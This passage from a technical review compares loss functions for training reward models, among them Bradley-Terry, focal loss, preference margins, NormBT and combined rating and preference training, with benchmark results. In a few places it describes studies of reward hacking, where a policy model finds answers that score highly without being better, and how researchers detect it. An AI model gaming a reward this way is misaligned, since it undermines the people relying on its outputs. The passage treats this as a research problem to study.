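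The selection was fairly crude. About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models write both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else. Mathematics and code made up 64% of the Magpie pairs they kept. They also lowered some scores by hand, because ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8B Llama model above those from 70B models. They do not claim the method is optimal.

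The smaller sources may have mattered more for hard pairs. OffsetBias supplied 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer reads well but contains a specific error, which is close to what Chat-Hard tests. The paper does not isolate the effect of OffsetBias, but an earlier 8B reward model trained with it scored 81.8 on Chat-Hard, compared with 67.3 for the 8B model trained on the 700,000-pair mixture.

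Changing the training data produced a trade-off between safety and general preference accuracy, even with the same loss. Liu and colleagues took pairs from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with answers that either refuse or comply. An early version of their reward model already ranked the ordinary pairs correctly, so they added only the adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. On their internal validation set, general preference accuracy fell by more than safety improved. When they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had ranked correctly, safety still improved and general accuracy hardly changed.

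That remedy discards exactly the pairs that focal loss would emphasise. A pair that a good reward model ranks wrongly may be hard, but it may also be mislabelled or express a preference that conflicts with the rest of the data. The paper gives no figures for this experiment and does not say which of these explains the result. It does show that extra weight on one kind of pair can lower chat accuracy, so a drop after a change of loss need not come from anything special about the new loss.

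### From 80,000 pairs to 26 million

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, extended the approach to 40 million public preference pairs. They curated 26 million of them and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

To curate the data, people first checked labels using search engines, code execution and language models. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the team identified the checked pairs that the current reward model misranked and pulled up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for labelling. This emphasised hard pairs by adding similar ones with new labels, whereas focal loss would have given hard pairs more weight but kept their existing labels. In a second stage, reward models and language models screened the remaining millions of pairs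 automatically.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs, built on an 8B Llama, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 86.5, while Skywork's 27B model from 2024 scored 42.1. On the mathematics pairs of JudgeBench, a set of difficult correctness judgements, it scored 89.3, slightly above the 87.5 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. On the code pairs, it got only 78.6% right, while o3-mini got them all right. A loss that depends only on margins can evidently teach a model to order many hard reasoning pairs. The model did less well on the Ties group of RewardBench 2, where margin size also counts, scoring 81.2 compared with 90.6 for a generative reward model that checks answers against written criteria.

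More data helped little without curation. In an earlier version of the dataset, 12 million uncurated pairs were no better than the small starting set, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the 70B model. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

Liu and colleagues also used the same loss to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. On a benchmark of verifiably correct answers, the model trained on UltraInteract, the Eurus team's reasoning data, scored highest of the 39 at 64.4, while one trained on human votes on chatbot answers scored 64.0. On RewardBench 2, the UltraInteract model scored only 47.4, compared with 65.8 for a model trained on all the datasets combined. Even with the plain loss, training on reasoning pairs alone produces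 a poor general-purpose reward model.

None of this compares losses on the curated data. The team chose Bradley-Terry mainly for "comparability and simplicity", and a different loss might do better on the same 26 million pairs. The closest comparison uses models that other developers derived from Skywork's 27B model by changing the loss or architecture. Two of them, LDL-Reward and QRM, scored higher than the original on RewardBench but lower overall on the seven benchmarks, at 71.0 and 65.0 against 71.2. Liu and colleagues caution that this finding covers only one model series.

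### Pairwise training on reasoning steps

Some evidence for pairwise losses comes from reasoning tasks. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical study of when such losses help, cites work on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. In that work, a search procedure estimated a numerical value for each step. Using these values to form pairs of better and worse steps and training on the pairs with Bradley-Terry gave higher accuracy in mathematics than training the model to predict the values. One likely reason is that search distinguishes good steps from bad ones more reliably than it estimates their exact values.

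*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a pairwise loss with pointwise cross-entropy on correct and incorrect steps that follow the same earlier text. The pairwise loss gave wrong steps lower scores and separated them more clearly from correct ones. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy pushing scores towards 1 and 0, while the pairwise loss directly optimizes their order. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies plain Bradley-Terry to whole reasoning traces, arguing that absolute scores for a prompt are unreliable. Unlike the Eurus team, both papers treat the lack of a fixed zero as harmless or even useful.

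The result does not carry over to every kind of data. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compared a reward model trained on pairs of images with one trained to predict people's numerical ratings, using each to train an image generator. The reward model trained on ratings led to better images, and the report adopted that method throughout. People had scored each image directly, so the absolute scores contained information that a preference between two images leaves out.

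### Bradley-Terry in current systems

Bradley-Terry remains common in 2026. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls scalar reward models of this type the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but objects that they compress many different preferences into one number. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement. Even this model is trained on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like that of a scalar model. Programs that verify answers supply the reward for checkable tasks.

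*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's recipe for training an open model, divides the work in a similar way. It uses verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and leaves open-ended quality to a last stage that uses an unmodified 8B reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. That stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These are good results for a Bradley-Terry reward model, but it did not have to judge the reasoning pairs in dispute.

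Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are an almost pure example of general chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind them. Annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, and a 70B reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss guides reinforcement learning. A second 70B model reads both answers together and predicts which one annotators prefer. The team uses it only to check whether the chatbot has learned to exploit the first reward model. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials with randomly assigned users.

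Here too, new data had a large effect with the loss unchanged. Adding the December 2024 annotations to the training set raised the reward model's accuracy from 61.9% to 74.2% on held-out pairs from that batch. Label noise also limits the improvement that can be measured on such data, whatever the loss. When three annotators judged each pair, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on the pairs where all three agreed. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, the same training changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

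The lack of a fixed zero did cause trouble when Nie and colleagues looked for training prompts that the chatbot handled badly. They first looked for prompts whose answers had low average scores, but long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic prompts turned up four times too often. The team switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score, since this variation does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. Another step in the pipeline still depends on that level, because it keeps the best of several answers for further training only if its score passes a fixed threshold.

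## The case for giving hard pairs more weight

Skywork's developers improved their reward model by changing the training pairs but not the loss. Other researchers keep the pairwise form of the loss but change how much each pair counts. The plain Bradley-Terry loss already gives the most weight to misranked pairs, but some researchers think easy pairs still dominate training because there are so many of them. Others want to strengthen the weak updates from pairs of near-identical answers.

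### Focal loss

The best-known reweighting comes from computer vision. An object detector examines about 100,000 candidate regions in an image, and nearly all of them are empty background. Each empty region adds little to the loss, but together they can swamp the few regions that contain an object. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced a factor that shrinks an example's loss as the model grows more confident of the right answer. For a preference pair, let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. The focal loss is then

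$$L = -(1 - p)^{\gamma} \log p.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry loss. With $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best for the detector, an easy pair with $p = 0.95$ gets a weight of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. A hard pair with $p = 0.55$ gets $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, which is 81 times as much.

InternLM2, a family of open language models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, brought the idea to reward modelling. The developers had up to 2.4 million pairs covering dialogue, poetry, summarisation, code, mathematics and other tasks, and they wanted to avoid overfitting to the many easy ones. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the weight as

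$$\left(1 - 2\max(0,\, p - \tfrac{1}{2})\right)^{\gamma},$$

again with $\gamma = 2$. For correctly ranked pairs this is exactly four times the original focal weight. Every misranked pair has a weight of 1, so it keeps its plain Bradley-Terry loss. In the table below, "push" is the size of the gradient on the reward margin.

| Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Bradley-Terry push | Focal weight | Focal push | InternLM2 weight | InternLM2 push |
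|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 (misranked) | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.95 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the pair at 0.55 produces a gradient nine times as large as the pair at 0.95. Under either focal version, the ratio is about 600, so the easy pair has almost no influence.

The InternLM2 loss also adds a penalty of $-0.02\,[\log(r + 5) + \log(5 - r)]$ on each score $r$. The penalty is lowest at zero and grows without limit as the score approaches 5 or −5. This keeps scores in the same range from one reward model to the next, so the developers did not have to retune the reinforcement-learning stage for each model. Unlike the Eurus direct-reward term, the penalty does not assign correct and incorrect answers to different sides of zero. Liu and colleagues tested InternLM2's weighting without this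 limit on the scores, under the name "focal loss with penalty", and it finished 0.4 points behind plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

The developers handled conflicts between kinds of preference separately, by writing a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of data. One reward model could then apply different standards to a poem and a program. During reinforcement learning, they added the matching prompt before scoring each answer.

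In Skywork's comparison of leading models, the 20B InternLM reward model had the highest Chat score, 98.9, along with 76.5 on Chat-Hard and 95.8 on Reasoning. This shows that a developer can give easy pairs less weight and still get excellent accuracy on Chat, the easiest split. The result can't establish that focal loss helped, because the model's data and prompts also differed from those of the other models.

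*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) also uses a focal Bradley-Terry loss, but with a much smaller $\gamma$, between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.7, the pair at 0.55 gets only 4.7 times the weight of the pair at 0.95. The paper's main change is to the architecture. Extra layers refine the network's internal representations, and the model combines scores from three summaries of the text: the last token, an average over the answer's tokens, and a learned weighted average. The mix varies with the prompt and the answer.

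AdaJudge was trained on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.3 for a model that used only the last token. Both models used the focal loss, so the comparison does not show whether that loss helps. On RM-Bench's hardest level, the AdaJudge model scored 43.0, which is worse than guessing. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained with the plain loss on far more data, scored about twice as high. Focal weighting was evidently not enough for the AdaJudge model to rank these pairs correctly.

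### Margins from the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how much better an answer is, which the plain loss ignores. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected ratings on a four-point scale and used them to set a required margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m).$$

Suppose the chosen answer currently scores one point above the rejected answer. Without a required margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of 0.27. With $m = 3$, the magnitude rises to 0.88 because the one-point gap is smaller than the required margin. Lambert gives the example of two answers that annotators rated 5 and 2, which gives a margin of 3.

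Meta tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The accuracies on its helpfulness test set were:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

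The margin method helps most on pairs that people find easy to judge, so in chat its effect is nearly the opposite of focal loss. Large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the most similar ones. Meta was content with this because it considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving its chatbot. Annotators also agreed less often about similar answers. As a side effect, margins split the scores into a high and a low cluster, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

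In reasoning, one answer can be strongly preferred to another with nearly identical text. A working program is much better than the same program with a single-character bug, so a margin could in principle strengthen the signal from such pairs. Xie and colleagues tested this on Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data with ratings. Requiring margins lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning split from 75.4 to 73.0 for a 2B model and from 71.7 to 70.0 for a 3B model. Multiplying each pair's loss by the rating difference instead raised accuracy to 78.1 and 72.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that noisy ratings explain the cases where margins hurt.

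Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the dataset grew. Annotators still rated preferences on a four-point scale, but Meta trained only on pairs where the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better". Code, reasoning and tool use made up about 13% of Llama 3's preference data, so the decision is mainly evidence about chat. Lambert notes that using the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

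### Weak updates from similar answers

Focal loss and margins change the gradient on the scores, while Xie and colleagues examine how that gradient propagates to the network's weights. They introduced their method, NormBT, in December 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

The chain rule splits the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,\nabla_\theta (r_c - r_r).$$

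The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model misranks the pair. The second measures how strongly the reward margin responds to a change in the weights. In the final layer the score is $w^\top h + b$, so the margin is $w^\top(h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the network's internal representations of the two answers. Differentiating with respect to $w$ leaves $h_c - h_r$, and the size of the gradient is

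$$\|\nabla_w L\| = (1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,\|h_c - h_r\|.$$

If the two answers have almost the same representation, the final layer barely changes, even when the model ranks them in the wrong order. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues assume that a change in the weights has similar effects on answers with similar representations. Under that assumption, the gradient is at most a constant times the error times the distance between the representations.

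This is only an upper limit, so they also measured how closely the second factor follows the distance. The correlation was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, and for Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later. Among pairs with about the same prediction error, gradients were larger when the distance was larger. On RewardBench, the Reasoning pairs lay closest together and produced the smallest gradients on average.

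In one of these pairs, the task is to write a Go program that finds a number's largest prime factor. The correct version checks whether each candidate factor `j` is prime. The wrong version checks the original number `n` instead, but is otherwise identical. A model trained with the plain loss ranks the two incorrectly, while one trained with NormBT ranks them correctly.

NormBT multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

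$$\tilde{w} = \frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and $\mu$ is a running mean of the distance. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch's average. Representations drift during training, and the running mean keeps the typical weight near 1 as they do. Training treats $\tilde{w}$ as a constant, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss simply by moving the two representations apart.

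Suppose the model misranks two pairs, each with a margin of −1 and therefore an error of 0.73. The representations are 1 unit apart in the first pair and 10 in the second, and the running mean distance is 5.5.

| Distance | Error | Final-layer gradient, plain loss | NormBT weight | Final-layer gradient, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 0.55 | 4.0 |

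The plain loss gives the second pair ten times the influence of the first, and NormBT makes their influence equal. Focal loss would keep the tenfold gap, because it gives pairs with the same margin the same weight.

Xie and colleagues trained two base models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and, separately, on Skywork's 80,000 pairs with the RewardBench overlaps removed. They tuned the learning rate of the plain-loss baselines with a grid search.

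| Training data and base model | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.3 | 40.4 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| | NormBT | 95.8 | 39.8 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama 3B | Bradley-Terry | 95.5 | 49.9 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| | NormBT | 96.9 | 49.8 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 81.3 | 73.4 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
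| | NormBT | 83.8 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 80.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 3B | Bradley-Terry | 86.0 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| | NormBT | 83.8 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 81.5 |

(The paper prints 75.2 as the average for the Llama baseline on Unified-Feedback, but its four splits average 74.7.)

Reasoning scores rose by 3 to 8 points in all four settings. Chat scores rose in three settings but fell by 2.2 points (eight pairs) in the fourth, where Safety also fell by 1.1 points. Changing the training data affected Chat and Chat-Hard scores much more than changing the loss did.

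NormBT barely changed Chat-Hard scores in any setting. The Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback did worse than guessing on Chat-Hard, so those pairs are hard. But the two answers in each pair are farther apart in representation than in the Reasoning pairs, so weak updates are probably not the problem. NormBT helps with close pairs, which are only one kind of hard pair. On RewardBench as a whole, the pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly were concentrated at small distances, as the theory predicts.

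Xie and colleagues also repeated the comparison with five random seeds for each loss, using 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The reasoning score rose from 65.3 to 70.5, a gain of 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1. The other three splits each changed by about half a point or less. Five runs per loss are better evidence than Skywork's single run, though the standard error leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

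Capping the size of the overall gradient at 5, a standard way to stabilise training, is simpler than NormBT and achieved part of its gain, raising Reasoning from 75.4 to 78.0 for the Gemma model on Unified-Feedback. Three variants of NormBT did no better than the plain loss. Reasoning was 65.0 without the running mean, 71.0 when distance was measured between averages over all tokens, and 75.4 when the angle between representations was used instead of distance.

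For a best-of-N test, Xie and colleagues used the Gemma reward models to choose among up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback then graded the chosen answers. Answers chosen with NormBT received higher grades than those chosen with the plain loss, either margin variant or label smoothing, which trains towards softened labels. Adding NormBT to each of those variants also improved them. Because the grader was itself a reward model, the test does not show that NormBT leads to more correct solutions being chosen.

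The largest model in these experiments has 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' 8B model scored 96.2 on Reasoning with the plain loss and the original Skywork data, compared with 67.1 for the 3B baseline here. A larger model may already separate similar answers well enough that NormBT adds little. Xie and colleagues also trained with stochastic gradient descent, while Skywork and InternLM2 used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight. Differences between pairs within a batch would still matter under AdamW, but the gain from NormBT might be a different size. Xie and colleagues did not compare NormBT with focal loss or use the reward models to train a language model.

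### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Some misranked pairs have the wrong label. Statisticians often handle bad data with robust losses, which reduce the influence of examples with large errors. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* describes focal loss as doing the opposite. With $\gamma = 2$, a mislabelled pair with a predicted probability of 0.05 produces a gradient about 3,000 times as large as a correctly labelled pair at 0.95. The ratio is 19 under Bradley-Terry and about 640 under InternLM2's version of focal loss.

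Wrong labels are common in some chat data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference data in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the averages were negative, even though the models had trained on those pairs. In one pair with a negative average, the labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

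On separate validation pairs, GPT-4's labels matched the original ones for 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Wang and colleagues also trained models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins, the pairs focal loss would have weighted most, did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the models.

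Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, blame model size instead. They trained language models with DPO and measured a pair's difficulty by its loss when the pair was held out of training. Removing the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs improved all four models they tested, on two datasets. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. Larger models could also use more of the hard data, with the best share of pairs to keep rising from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model.

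The reversal test is weaker than it looks, because reversing labels helps only if most of them were wrong. If 30% of the labels in the hardest group were bad, reversing them all would leave 70% bad. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and under either, giving the highest-loss pairs more weight would probably have hurt these models.

NormBT is less exposed to this problem because its weight depends on distance, not error. The answers about studying for a test are so different that NormBT would probably reduce that pair's weight. NormBT is more vulnerable to near-duplicates with arbitrary labels. In one pair from Wang and colleagues, both answers to a request for a running routine only ask what kind the user wants, and the average margin is 0.003. NormBT would probably increase the weight of such a pair, whatever its label, whereas Llama 3's filter would probably remove it.

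Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a close pair can be uninformative, or it can be difficult and meaningful. They argue that most of theirs are meaningful, because most of the data was labelled by people or curated by developers, and because they removed pairs with tied ratings. This is only partly reassuring for the Skywork data, since people labelled only 17% of the pairs in the original release and ArmoRM labelled 73%. The argument is stronger for pairs labelled by running a program or checking a known answer, because two almost identical programs can correctly get different labels.

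*Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights training pairs by their estimated effect on the model rather than by difficulty. The method starts with a reward model trained on Skywork's data with the Bradley-Terry loss, and estimates how extra weight on each pair would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench. It then uses these estimates to choose a weight for each pair that should produce a desired change, such as less reliance on style, and retrains the model with those weights. A hard pair gains weight only if it is likely to contribute to that change, so a mislabelled pair need not gain any.

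## The case for training on ratings as well as preferences

Focal loss and NormBT change how much a pair counts, but the pair's label still records only which answer was better. Annotators can also rate each answer on its own. Some researchers see no need to choose between preferences and these absolute scores, since a reward model can learn from both.

### What a rating records

A regression reward model learns to predict numerical ratings of single answers. If annotators give an answer the rating $s$ and the model outputs $r$, the loss is the squared error $(r - s)^2$. With several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, the model has one output for each, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors.

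Suppose annotators rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. Both pairs have the same preference label, so Bradley-Terry training has no information about which pair contains the better answers. Regression trains the reward model to predict the ratings themselves. Its scores are then comparable across prompts, and a developer can discard all answers below some threshold. Pointwise cross-entropy on correctness labels also gives each answer its own target, but the only targets are correct and incorrect.

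Preferences contain some information that ratings don't. Two answers may both deserve a 3 even though nearly everyone prefers one of them, and training by regression on the ratings then pushes both towards the same score.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Until 2024, no public dataset had both ratings and preferences collected with equal care for the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA provided both and ran the first comparison of the two losses on matched data. For each of about 10,000 prompts, annotators rated two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

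Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs where even those three disagreed widely or the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 training pairs. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

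The team trained regression models on all five attributes and on helpfulness alone. For the preferences, they tried plain Bradley-Terry, the margin loss from Llama 2 and a new scaled Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. A "much better" pair thus counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. If the reward model already ranks a "much better" pair correctly with a margin of 1, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the Llama 2 loss 2.13. If it ranks the pair wrongly with a margin of −3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the Llama 2 loss 6.00. The scaled loss is therefore more lenient when the order is right and harsher when it is badly wrong. NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to choose "much better" when only one answer was correct, so this loss gives such pairs triple weight.

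All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
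| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The differences are larger on individual splits, where helpfulness regression beat plain Bradley-Terry by 3.9 points on Chat-Hard (about 18 pairs) and 4.1 on Safety (about 30 pairs), but lost 2.1 points on Reasoning. Scaling the loss also raised Chat-Hard and Safety and lowered Reasoning, even with the extra weight on correctness. In contrast,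 Xie and colleagues raised Reasoning for their 2B and 3B models by multiplying the loss by the rating difference, though those models started far lower on that split, at 72 to 75, and had more room to improve.

The best results came from regression on the helpfulness ratings followed by scaled Bradley-Terry training on the preferences. When the team derived the preference pairs from the ratings instead of using real preferences, the average was 92.9, no better than with regression alone. This is the clearest sign in the study that the two kinds of label contain different information. Reversing the two stages gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry scores, which ranged from about −35 to 5 and so produced very large squared errors when regression began.

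The last row of the table shows a model made by extrapolation, which extends the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model further in the same direction. The team tried 28 step sizes. The resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Compared with plain Bradley-Terry, it gained 5.4 points on Chat-Hard and 4.6 on Safety, but only 0.2 on Reasoning.

Small differences in the table deserve caution because, for each model, the team reported whichever of four checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench itself. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark lowered the 93.7 score to 93.3.

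Chat-Hard scores also depend on whether humans or GPT-4 labelled the test. The final model scored 85.7, against 91.4 for Skywork's 27B model. It trailed by at most 2.2 points on the groups with human labels, but by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's judgements from OffsetBias, which was part of its training data.

### One network with two outputs

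Instead of training in stages, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of label at once. One network produces a representation of the answer, and two linear layers, or heads, read it. One head gives a single preference score $r$, while the other gives a rating $r_k$ for each attribute $k$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) + \sum_k (r_k - s_k)^2,$$

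averaged over preference pairs for the first term and over rated answers for the second. The two sets of answers can be different. After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, at no extra cost.

A short bound connects the two terms. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so an error in the margin changes the predicted preference probability by at most a quarter of that error. If the errors on the two answers are unrelated and average zero, the typical error in the margin is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of a single score. Therefore

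$$\mathbb{E}\,|P - P^*| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}},$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that one answer beats the other and $P^*$ is the true one. Zhang and colleagues add a theorem that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower squared error than separate training, because both datasets improve the shared representation.

The bound is of little use for close pairs. If judges would split 55 to 45, an error of 0.05 is enough to erase the preference, and the bound falls to 0.05 only when the MSE falls to 0.02. A good ranking also doesn't require low squared error, since adding a constant to every score can raise the error without changing the order.

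The experiments concern reward hacking, in which a language model or a best-of-N search finds answers that score highly without being better. Zhang and colleagues trained 2B reward models on Skywork's pairs and on NVIDIA's ratings. They used only rated answers that also appeared in the pairs, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then optimised answers to prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, by reinforcement learning and by choosing among up to 405 answers. They used a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback to measure true quality.

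The two-head model beat every alternative, and the judge's scores for it rose steadily in both tests. A rival method that adds a text-generation objective to reward modelling did well under reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N its answers got worse as N grew. Averaging separately trained preference and ratings models was steadier, but in best-of-N it did worse than the preference model alone because the ratings model was weak. With 7B reward models, the two-head model again did best, though neither plain Bradley-Terry nor the rival method showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. Like the best-of-N test of NormBT, these tests do not measure correctness.

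RewardBench gives results by split. In each pair of rows below, the first model was trained on preferences alone, and the second is the preference head of a two-head model that was also trained on ratings.

| Base model, preference pairs | Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
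| | Two heads | 96.1 | 45.5 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 94.7 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| | Two heads | 96.1 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 96.6 | 52.4 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 76.3 |
| | Two heads | 97.8 | 55.3 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 94.9 | 51.7 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| | Two heads | 95.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

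Here Reasoning rose by 4 to 12 points and Chat-Hard by 3 to 8. But the two-head models were also trained on more answers, and the baselines look weak. Xie and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate, reached an average of 72.2 with the plain loss on a Gemma 2B model and 80,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, almost matching the 72.8 of the two-head model trained on five times as many pairs. Label smoothing alone also raised Reasoning more in the first setting, to 77.4.

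A smaller test trained a 3B Llama model on the same answers with and without their ratings. Adding the ratings raised the Reasoning score from 36.7 to 49.6 and hardly changed the other splits on balance. Guessing earns 50, so the model improved only to about chance and had not learned to judge reasoning.

Joint training improved the ratings head mostly on chat and safety. For Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, it raised that head's Chat score from 71.8 to 94.4 and Safety from 54.3 to 83.6, but Reasoning only from 78.0 to 79.7.

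### Forty base models

NVIDIA's near tie came from a single 70B base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same NVIDIA data to train 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters with each loss. Regression won for 37 of them, usually by a wide margin. The averages over all 40 were:

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
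|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 73.5 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 62.5 |
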